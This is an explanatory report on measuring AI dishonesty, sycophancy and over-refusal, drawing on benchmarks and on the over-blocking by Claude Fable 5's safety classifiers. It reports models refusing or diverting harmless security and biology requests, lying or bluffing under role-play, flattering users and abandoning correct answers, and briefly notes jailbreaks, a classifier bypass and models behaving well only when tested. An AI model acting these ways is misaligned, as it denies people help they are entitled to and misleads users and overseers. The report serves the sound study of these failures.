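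A dog may learn to whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, and its owner may wrongly conclude that it needs the toilet. The dog may be trying to create that belief, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could look for evidence of intent by checking whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is plainly skeptical. A single false answer from a chatbot likewise doesn't show whether the chatbot is trying to mislead, and many tests record nothing else.

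Role-play also makes dishonest answers hard to count. In one MASK example, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a dramatic scene in which the agent assures the President that all is well, including descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would label this a lie, but it reads like fiction written on request. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer models mostly said they were implausible.

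A prompt may also change the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. After MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always went back to its own name when a message said it could stop role-playing. If being told it was Qwen changed what Gemini believed, then "I am Qwen" was false but sincere, and it would be wrong to count it as a lie because it contradicts an answer from another conversation.

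Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's answers with a question meant to take it out of its role, asking whether the earlier answer had been truthful. Its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. This supports the claim that the model had the correct information available, but it can't distinguish deceit from role-play, because a model that had only been playing a role would give the same replies once out of it.

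A tester can still count failures without knowing what the model believed or intended. Someone who relies on a false report has the same problem whether or not the model meant to deceive them. Smith and colleagues allow that measuring false statements regardless of belief "might be a promising practical approach", although they wouldn't call the result a deception detector. They also point out that developers can measure and reduce flattery from behavior alone. They worry about a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test. A low count of false statements is weak evidence against that kind of scheming, but a behavioral count is still good evidence about everyday dishonesty.

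### A definition for counting

A workable definition is that an answer is an honesty failure if it asserts to the person the model is talking to, as fact, something that contradicts either

- the record of what the model received and did, or
- the answer that the same version of the model gives consistently when asked neutrally.

Fiction that the person asked for doesn't count as dishonest. The failure rate is the share of failures among the answers a tester could check in one of these two ways. Confident claims on which the neutral answers disagree need to be counted separately, as bluffs, because the remedy is for the model to abstain.

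Under this definition, Gemini fails if it tells an unsuspecting user that it is Qwen, regardless of what it "believes". A model also fails if it reports a search that it never ran. A developer can easily check the logs for the search. The neutral questions add three to five queries per claim, so a developer would probably use them only on a sample of real conversations.

The count excludes sincere errors, however harmful, which belong in a measure of accuracy. It also excludes propaganda that a user requests for others to read, which is better counted as a failure to refuse. A model that gave the same false answer under neutral questioning as under pressure would pass, because the test can't distinguish a consistent lie from a false belief. A model that misled by choosing which facts to include would usually pass too. The slanted loan summaries might contain no false statements, and a grader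 could detect the slant only by comparing many summaries of similar applicants.

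## Counting sycophantic answers

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan and the chatbot calls it excellent. The plan may be excellent, the chatbot may be opening kindly before it criticizes, or the chatbot may be flattering the user. A tester can't tell which from one answer, but can learn more by submitting the same plan again and changing only what the user seems to want to hear, for instance by saying that a rival wrote it. If the praise disappears, it had little to do with the plan. Most tests of sycophancy make this kind of comparison.

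Much of this research starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested, across four kinds of writing task. The paper also examined records of which answers people preferred, the kind of data developers use to train assistants. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, so training on these preferences rewards agreement. They also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

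### Giving in under pushback

In the simplest test, a researcher asks a model a question with a known answer and then challenges its reply without giving a reason. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports an early experiment of this type. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested several languages and found that a GPT model abandoned 21% to 23% of its correct answers under pressure, while a Llama model abandoned 47% to 73%.

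Other tests measure how long a model keeps its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which has 500 conversations of five turns each. The benchmark records the turn on which the model first abandons its position and the number of times it changes sides. A model that would give in on the sixth turn gets a perfect score. *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's last reply.

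For current models, the most detailed results come from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 390 sycophancy scenarios, a simulated user with a personal story presses the model over five messages, and a grading model then scores the whole conversation. Under ordinary instructions, failure rates for eight models ranged from 26.2% of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). *FIGS* also tested four of the models with a prompt telling them to hold their position under pressure while staying warm.

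| Model | Failure rate per conversation, ordinary instructions | With the added prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

The researchers tuned that prompt against their own grading rules, so it may help less elsewhere. Still, a few paragraphs of instructions cut the rate by about half or more, so a claim about a model's sycophancy has to include the instructions the model was given.

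These rates also reflect a hard test and a strict threshold. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This raises the rates, probably most of all for DeepSeek. A conversation fails if it contains even one flattering clause that could be deleted without changing the advice. The sycophancy changed what the reply recommended or conveyed, or did something worse, in only about a third of the failures. Of all the failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test of single answers would have missed most of them.

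*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic judged 9% of them sycophantic. The rate was 25% when the subject was a relationship and 18% when the user pushed back.

### Praise and approval

A model can flatter someone without changing its position on anything, and a test based on changed answers would miss that flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. One of the four tests in *Syco-bench* measures how much more a model favors an idea when the user claims it than when someone else does. The tester doesn't need to know how good the idea is, because it is the same both times.

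Approval of a user's conduct is harder to check because there is no answer key. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference judgments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One user had found no trash bins in a park and left bags of trash on a tree branch. The top comment blamed the user, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". On 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, eight models judged the poster not to be in the wrong 42% of the time on average, with a range from 18% to 65%.

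A model that disagrees with Reddit may simply have different moral standards. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore presented each of 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side, and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not in the wrong. The average for 11 models was 48%. The rate was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

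The paired design still can't separate deference to the user from leniency toward whoever a story is about. One of the study's experiments suggests that leniency matters a good deal. When the researchers rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of the conflicts, down from 40%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate hardly changed. The researchers present the rewriting as a remedy with limited effect, but the result could also mean that much of the approval was never directed at the user. The rate at which GPT-4o emotionally reassured both sides fell much more, from 69% to 29%.

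### Giving in and updating on evidence

A model should change its mind when the user gives it a good reason. Pulipaka and colleagues illustrate this with a team lead who believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the team lead only insists ("I need you to take my side"), the model should keep saying that nothing proves intent. If the team lead then shows it a verified message in which the colleague admits withholding the work, the model should revise its view. A test that counts changes of position would count giving in to the insistence the same as responding to the evidence.

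They measured how much this matters by running 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. SYCON Bench's scoring recorded a change of side in 25 of them and so counted those 25 as failures. Their own grader found nothing wrong with 14 of the 25 and faulted the other 11 for unrelated reasons.

The same confusion affects the headline figure from *SycEval*, a test in which models answer mathematical and medical questions and then face a rebuttal. It reports sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, but this includes the 43.52% in which the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one. The model moved from right to wrong in only 14.66%. Even a change to the right answer is sycophantic if the model made it merely because the user objected. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether a revision was justified depends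 on the support the model had at the time, regardless of whether the new answer proves right.

*Are You Sure?* points out that if a test counts only how often a model gives in, a model trained never to change its answer would get a perfect score. Shapira and colleagues therefore measured both giving in and stubbornness on multiple-choice questions. The prompt contained a suggestion that contradicted the model's original answer, and half of the suggestions were correct. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source presented as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook.

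| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Judging by the second column, Opus 5 mostly ignores suggestions, whoever makes them, which makes it look far less sycophantic in the first column. The more that instructions against sycophancy reduced deference to the user, the more they also reduced deference to the source (a correlation of 0.87 for the four leading models tested). In smaller open models, disabling the few internal weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

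Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy occurs mainly because models give unsupported claims too much weight, and less because they seek approval. In one experiment, they told models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models followed the user's false belief about as often as before.

The two studies differ on how reluctant models are to update. In 16 runs of their test, Pulipaka and colleagues found no case in which a model wrongly refused to revise its view. This is probably because their simulated user supplies facts, such as the colleague's message, whereas a textbook's bare verdict gives the model nothing to reason about. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* scores models on whether they accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

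### Departure from Bayesian updating

Some questions have no answer key, and a user's opinion can be real, if weak, evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, propose to measure sycophancy against Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. For an outcome X and evidence E, the rule gives

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

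The tester asks the model for each probability on the right, computes what the model should conclude, and compares that with the model's actual conclusion.

Suppose a model forecasts whether a negotiation will end in a deal, and starts at 50%. The evidence is that the buyer has asked about delivery dates. The model thinks a buyer would do this 70% of the time if a deal were coming and 30% of the time if not. Bayes' rule gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%. The tester now asks for the model's forecast in three ways:

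| Opinion in the prompt | Model's forecast | Odds of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.33 to 1 |
| A stranger believes there will be a deal | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| The user believes there will be a deal | 95% | 19 to 1 |

The first forecast matches the model's own numbers exactly, and the last is 25 points too high. Some of that rise may be reasonable, since other people's opinions carry information, so the stranger's opinion serves as the control. Atwell and colleagues measure each shift as a change in log odds. The part due to the user is ln(19/4), or 1.56, out of a total of ln(19/2.33), or 2.10.

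Controlling for the effect of a stranger's opinion reveals a large difference between two models whose total shifts look similar. Stating the user's opinion shifted GPT-4o mini by 0.40 and Llama 3.2 3B by 0.55. A stranger's opinion alone accounted for 0.32 of GPT-4o mini's shift, leaving 0.08 attributable to the user. A stranger's opinion had almost no effect on Llama, and the part attributable to the user was 0.62.

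Bayes' rule tests only whether a model's probabilities fit together, so a model with badly mistaken beliefs can pass. Sycophancy can even improve the score. If a model reacts too little to evidence, a push toward the user's view may accidentally bring it closer to the correct figure, which Atwell and colleagues found repeatedly. It is therefore safer to measure the difference between the user's effect and the stranger's. The method also works only for questions whose answers are probabilities, which rules out praise and most personal advice.

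### Whether the measures agree

Different measures of sycophancy mostly don't agree. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the four parts of Syco-bench, so a model's score on one part is a poor predictor of its score on another. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise correspond to separate patterns of activity inside the models, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken either one without affecting the other.

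The often-cited disagreement between SycEval and ELEPHANT about Gemini is weaker evidence than it looks. SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested and ELEPHANT ranked it as the least, but SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT used Gemini 1.5 Flash. SycEval's three models were also within six percentage points of one another, and most of the answers it counted as sycophantic were corrections of wrong answers. GPT-5's results within ELEPHANT are a better example of a model ranking differently on different measures. It was among the models least likely to tell both sides of a conflict that they weren't in the wrong, but it accepted users' doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", about 95% of the time, more than any other model.

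Experts don't agree on what counts as sycophancy either. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, and 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but their ratings of 24 specific behaviors agreed only weakly. On average, they rated abandoning a correct answer under pushback as the most sycophantic. They also considered unwarranted praise sycophantic, but were close to neutral on a deferential tone. Research has concentrated on the clearest case. Of 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, and one dealt with implied deference to a user's abilities or status.

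Automatic scores may also miss what people would call sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that none of the measures it reviewed asked people how they perceived the answers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has human judges read a conversation and then rate eight items. Their ratings separate into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A developer that reports one sycophancy rate has therefore probably measured only one of several behaviors, and a low rate of giving in on facts is poor evidence about flattery or sycophancy in personal advice.

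### What sycophantic answers do to users

How much each of these behaviors deserves counting depends partly on the harm it does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who got sycophantic answers became less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Participants still rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

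*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how even a careful reasoner can be misled. A user tells a chatbot which rule he thinks explains some data, and the chatbot returns examples chosen to fit his guess. He treats them as independent evidence and becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. In an experiment, sycophantic answers made people less likely to discover a hidden rule and more confident in their guesses.

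Users often fail to notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. One participant got no alternative ideas from the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed this on not asking open-ended questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it contradicted a misconception the participant still held.

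A friendly tone doesn't seem to explain all of these effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. Both had the same instructions on tone and style, so the effect described in the title probably comes from affirming people's views. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that separated two ingredients of sycophantic answers. Validating language mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's opinions more extreme.

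User ratings are a poor way to grade sycophancy because users tend to rate sycophantic answers higher and often miss their effects, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The harm seems to come more from what an answer leads people to believe or do than from its warmth. This is a reason to count an answer as sycophantic only if its conclusion changed, however friendly its wording.

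### A paired definition and two borderline cases

For counting, an answer is a sycophancy failure if it meets three conditions:

- Its conclusion, assessment or recommendation moves toward the user when the tester changes only the user's stated view, authorship or side of a conflict, and adds no evidence.
- The move is large enough to change what the user would believe or do. For numerical answers, the tester states a minimum shift in advance.
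- The move is away from a stated reference judgment, such as an answer key, an expert panel or a crowd's verdict. Where none exists, the reference is the model's own answer to the neutral version.

The failure rate is the share of pairs that fail. Because answers vary at random, the tester should also run the neutral version several times to see how often the conclusion changes without any user opinion. A second set of pairs, in which the user offers good evidence, would catch a model that passes by never changing its answer. The tester should count needless disagreement separately.

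Graders can still differ over individual answers. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a recruiter who told a candidate that he was sure to get a job, then stopped replying when the managers chose someone else. The model told the recruiter that the situation "feels awful" and that it didn't think the recruiter was malicious, but that the promise had done real harm and the recruiter should admit the mistake to the candidate. ELEPHANT's scorer for emotional validation flags this reply because it comforts the user, while the FIGS grader passes it because it reaches the right conclusion. It also passes under the paired definition if the model still blames the recruiter when the candidate tells the story.

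In the other case, a model answers a factual question correctly, the user reports that a lookup tool gave a different answer, and the model switches. Graders may disagree about whether the model is giving in, since the user has shown no proof, or updating, since a lookup result is normally good evidence and users seldom invent one. Shapira and colleagues found that such a report moved most models nearly as much as a result from the tool itself. The tester can separate the two readings by attributing the same report to a stranger. If the model switches just as often, it is credulous rather than sycophantic, and the wrong answer should be counted as an accuracy error.

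## Counting the opposite errors

A model that refused every request would never help anyone do harm, but it would be useless. A standard for calling refusal solved must therefore also limit how often the model declines harmless requests, an error researchers call over-refusal. It typically happens when a harmless request resembles a harmful one, such as when a programmer asks how to "kill" a process, which means to stop a running program.

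For honesty, the opposite error is excessive abstention, where a model says "I don't know" to a question it could have answered correctly. For sycophancy, it is needless disagreement, where a model disputes a correct statement or ignores good evidence, or coldness, where it withholds deserved credit or sympathy. In each case, a developer can push the original failure rate close to zero by tolerating enough of the opposite error.

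### Thresholds and base rates

A safety classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary traffic, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces many wrong blocks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000 requests.

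- Harmful requests blocked: 100 × 0.999 = 99.9
- Harmless requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

The classifier blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one, so 98% of its blocks are mistakes. This ratio depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. On a test set in which half the requests are harmful, the same classifier would make one wrong block for every 200 correct ones. Catching more harmful requests would hardly improve the ratio, because the classifier already catches nearly all of them. To reach one wrong block per correct block, the developer would have to cut the error rate on harmless requests from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000.

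The next table shows the effect of moving this classifier's threshold, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Real scores are less regular, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

| Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,900 | Harmless blocks per harmful block |
|---|---|---|---|
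| 99% | 1 | 420 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 26,000 | 260 |
| 99.999% | 0.001 | 81,000 | 810 |

Going from 99.9% to 99.99% blocks another 21,000 harmless requests and catches, on average, 0.09 more harmful ones. That is about 230,000 harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one caught, far more than the average of 260. This tradeoff might still be justified if the harmful request could contribute to a weapon that kills thousands of people, but it would be absurd for a request for copyrighted song lyrics.

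### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made this trade deliberately with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners because it is good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the public model's classifiers block some requests that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the "safety margin" and made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

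A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a borderline request past the classifier may not work for a plainly dangerous one. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind. The company expected the false alarms to frustrate users but accepted them so it could release the model's other abilities widely.

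In a later post, Anthropic sorted requests about cybersecurity into four categories. "Dual use" means that a request could serve attackers or defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
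| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, security news | Allow, though the margin causes some false alarms |

Security researchers complained within a day of the release. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM saying that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. According to SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the security veteran Matt Suiche found that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic later listed secure coding as benign use, so this was a false alarm by the company's own standard. The safeguards also affected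 biology questions. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) shows basic questions about cancer going to a less capable model, and quotes a spokesperson saying that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative".

The margin grew when Anthropic restored the model on July 1, after a suspension prompted by US export controls, with a new classifier to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Three days later, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reported that the model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat.

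These complaints suggest that over-refusal falls mostly on security professionals, though they don't show how often it happens. If security professionals sent 1% of a service's harmless requests and received all of its wrong blocks, an overall over-refusal rate of 0.5% would mean that half of their harmless requests were blocked. Penetration testers may be blocked even more often, because Anthropic deliberately blocks much of their ordinary work.

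A wrong block also harms some users more than others. Anthropic passes most blocked requests to a weaker Opus model, so the user usually still gets an answer. For a simple debugging question, that answer may be nearly as good. But a researcher who chose Fable 5 because the weaker model couldn't do the job has in effect been refused.

### Reducing false alarms

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which causes more misses, or by building a classifier that better separates the two kinds of request. In the bell-curve example, moving the curves farther apart by 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of their width) would remove 85% of the wrong blocks without adding misses.

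Anthropic reports a reduction of the same size in biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to specify which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. If the original classifier diverted nearly every biology question, and people kept asking the same ones, roughly 15% would still be diverted. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain off limits, so the model still isn't usable for professional drug development.

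Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. "Generally" is too vague to show whether the number of misses stayed the same. The company's figure for Fable 5.1, released in September, is incomplete in a similar way. Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. That could mean a fall from ten interruptions per session to four, or from one interruption every ten sessions to one every 25. To know how much of the improvement came from a better classifier, readers would also need the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change.

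Developers can also set different blocking thresholds for different users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way to block fewer legitimate requests. If harmful requests are rarer among verified hospital staff than among anonymous users, a blocked request from the staff is more likely to be legitimate, so the developer can justify a higher threshold for blocking them. The benefit disappears if attackers can obtain verified accounts.

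### Combining both errors in one score

Several benchmarks pair harmful requests with harmless ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts that combine harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. The lab marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a larger benchmark that also has a harmless set and a toxic set. The lab's version grades answers by looking for refusal phrases, so it could miss a model that avoids the question without refusing.

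The newest attempt is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score built from four public evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench, and one of its own that tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so they are a harder test than ordinary traffic.

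The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as attacks on computer systems, child abuse, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not yet cover sycophancy, deception or bias. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, and tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is realistic because someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifiers off, but the index may therefore compare one company's whole product with another company's model alone.

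Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, a statistic that weights the two errors equally:

J = share of should-refuse prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.01 because it refuses almost nothing in either group.

The choice of formula can decide which model looks safer. Suppose two models are scored with a weighted mean that puts 70% of the weight on refusals.

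| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Weighted mean | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 70% | 90.9 | 0.70 |
| B | 90% | 93% | 90.9 | 0.83 |

A and B have the same weighted mean, and B has the higher Youden's J, yet B helps with harmful requests a hundred times as often as A. A combined score can help a buyer make a shortlist, but it can't show that refusal is solved, because a good result on harmless requests can offset an unacceptable failure rate on harmful ones.

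### Whether less bluffing and flattery means more caution and contrariness

The evidence on honesty shows that avoiding false answers means losing some correct ones, but the trade is favorable. Kalai and colleagues tried a double check on GPT-5, in which the model abstains if its two answers disagree. This must have raised abstentions from about 7% to 44% of questions. For every 100 questions, the user avoided about 30 false answers and lost seven correct ones. This is worthwhile unless a false answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

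Some scoring rules now penalize underconfidence in correct answers as well as overconfidence in wrong ones. In the second version of its Decision Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scores each answer from 0 to 100. Correct answers score above 50 and wrong ones below, and the model's stated confidence moves the score within each half, so a correct but unsure answer scores lower than a correct and confident one. Two of the tests in the index also let the model decline to answer, with the option worded in ten different ways so that a model can't do well just by recognizing one phrase.

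The results for sycophancy conflict. The figures from Shapira and colleagues imply that Claude Opus 5 was considerably stubborn. Half of the suggestions were correct, but it adopted only 27% of the suggestions from trustworthy sources. Even if all the ones it adopted were correct, it rejected at least 23 of every 50 correct suggestions, or 46%. Pulipaka and colleagues found no such stubbornness when their simulated users supplied facts. A test of needless disagreement should therefore include both corrections that experts give without evidence and cases where users supply new evidence.

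Coldness is harder to count because users are poor judges of it. In a satisfaction survey, someone who dislikes being corrected may call an accurate model cold. A fairer test would show the model good and bad work by the same user and check whether the good work gets the credit independent experts think it deserves.

### Stating both limits

A two-sided target sets a separate limit for each type of error, so a model can't make up for exceeding one limit by staying well below the other.

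| Behavior | First limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Share of harmful requests that get usable help | Share of harmless requests that the system declines, blocks or passes to a weaker model |
| Honesty | Share of checkable answers that are dishonest, with bluffs counted separately | Share of questions on which the model abstains, among those it answers correctly when required to answer |
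| Sycophancy | Share of pairs in which the conclusion moves toward the user without evidence | Share of pairs in which the model rejects good evidence or disputes a correct statement |

The tester has to measure both errors on the same version with the same settings. Otherwise, a company could report its catch rate from a strict setting and its over-refusal rate from a lenient one, even though no user would get a system that achieved both. The tester should draw the harmless requests from the system's operational profile and report results separately for a second sample of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

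A complete target for refusal might let a model give usable help on at most 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly block at most 1 in 2,000 harmless ones. In the service with a million requests, that would permit an average of 0.1 harmful answers and about 500 wrong blocks. The target should also cap the rate of wrong blocks for the worst-affected group of legitimate users, for example at 1 in 50, because otherwise all 500 could fall on a few nurses and security engineers.

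## Choosing a target rate

The limit of 1 in 1,000 harmful requests was only an example. To set such a limit, safety engineers decide how much harm is tolerable, estimate how often the dangerous situation arises, and calculate the failure rate that keeps harm within that amount.

### Aviation: one failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has the best-known target of this kind. Any one catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, should occur no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the number to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s.

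1. Tolerated accident rate: severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Share due to systems: roughly 10% of those accidents came from the design of the airplane's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together.
3. Number of failure conditions: nobody could practically add up every possible catastrophic failure, so the officials assumed that there were at most 100 and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

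All three inputs were round estimates, but the result is plausible. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, estimates that the world's airliners fly 5 × 10⁷ hours a year. If every airplane had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each occurring at exactly the maximum allowed rate, system failures would cause five accidents a year, compared with the approximately 40 airliner accidents a year that Bishop counts from all causes.

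Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect on people aboard | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ |

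A manufacturer can't get FAA approval with a calculated failure rate alone. With narrow exceptions, the FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It also rejects a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Industrial protection: failures per demand and per hour

Factories and railways use an international standard, IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026) that engineers measure a safety function's failure rate per demand if it faces less than one demand a year on average, and per hour if it faces more or runs continuously.

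| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A simple product connects the failure probability to harm:

rate of hazardous events = rate of demands × probability of failure per demand

If the pressure gets too high once a year and the valve system fails on 1 in 200 demands, a hazardous event happens about once in 200 years. An engineer who knows the tolerable frequency of hazardous events can divide it by the frequency of demands to find the highest acceptable failure probability.

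Lundteigen considers a requirement below 10⁻⁵ per demand unrealistic for a single safety function. When engineers derive such a requirement, they redesign the plant to rely less on that function. Some industries rule out even SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, although railway signaling relies on it.

### Tolerable risk in British regulation

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts from the risk to each person. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes three regions of risk.

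- Unacceptable: an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. HSE rules out such activities whatever their benefits, except in exceptional circumstances.
- Tolerable: a risk between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000, provided the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.
- Broadly acceptable: a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. HSE regards it as insignificant and adequately controlled, and wouldn't usually ask for more.

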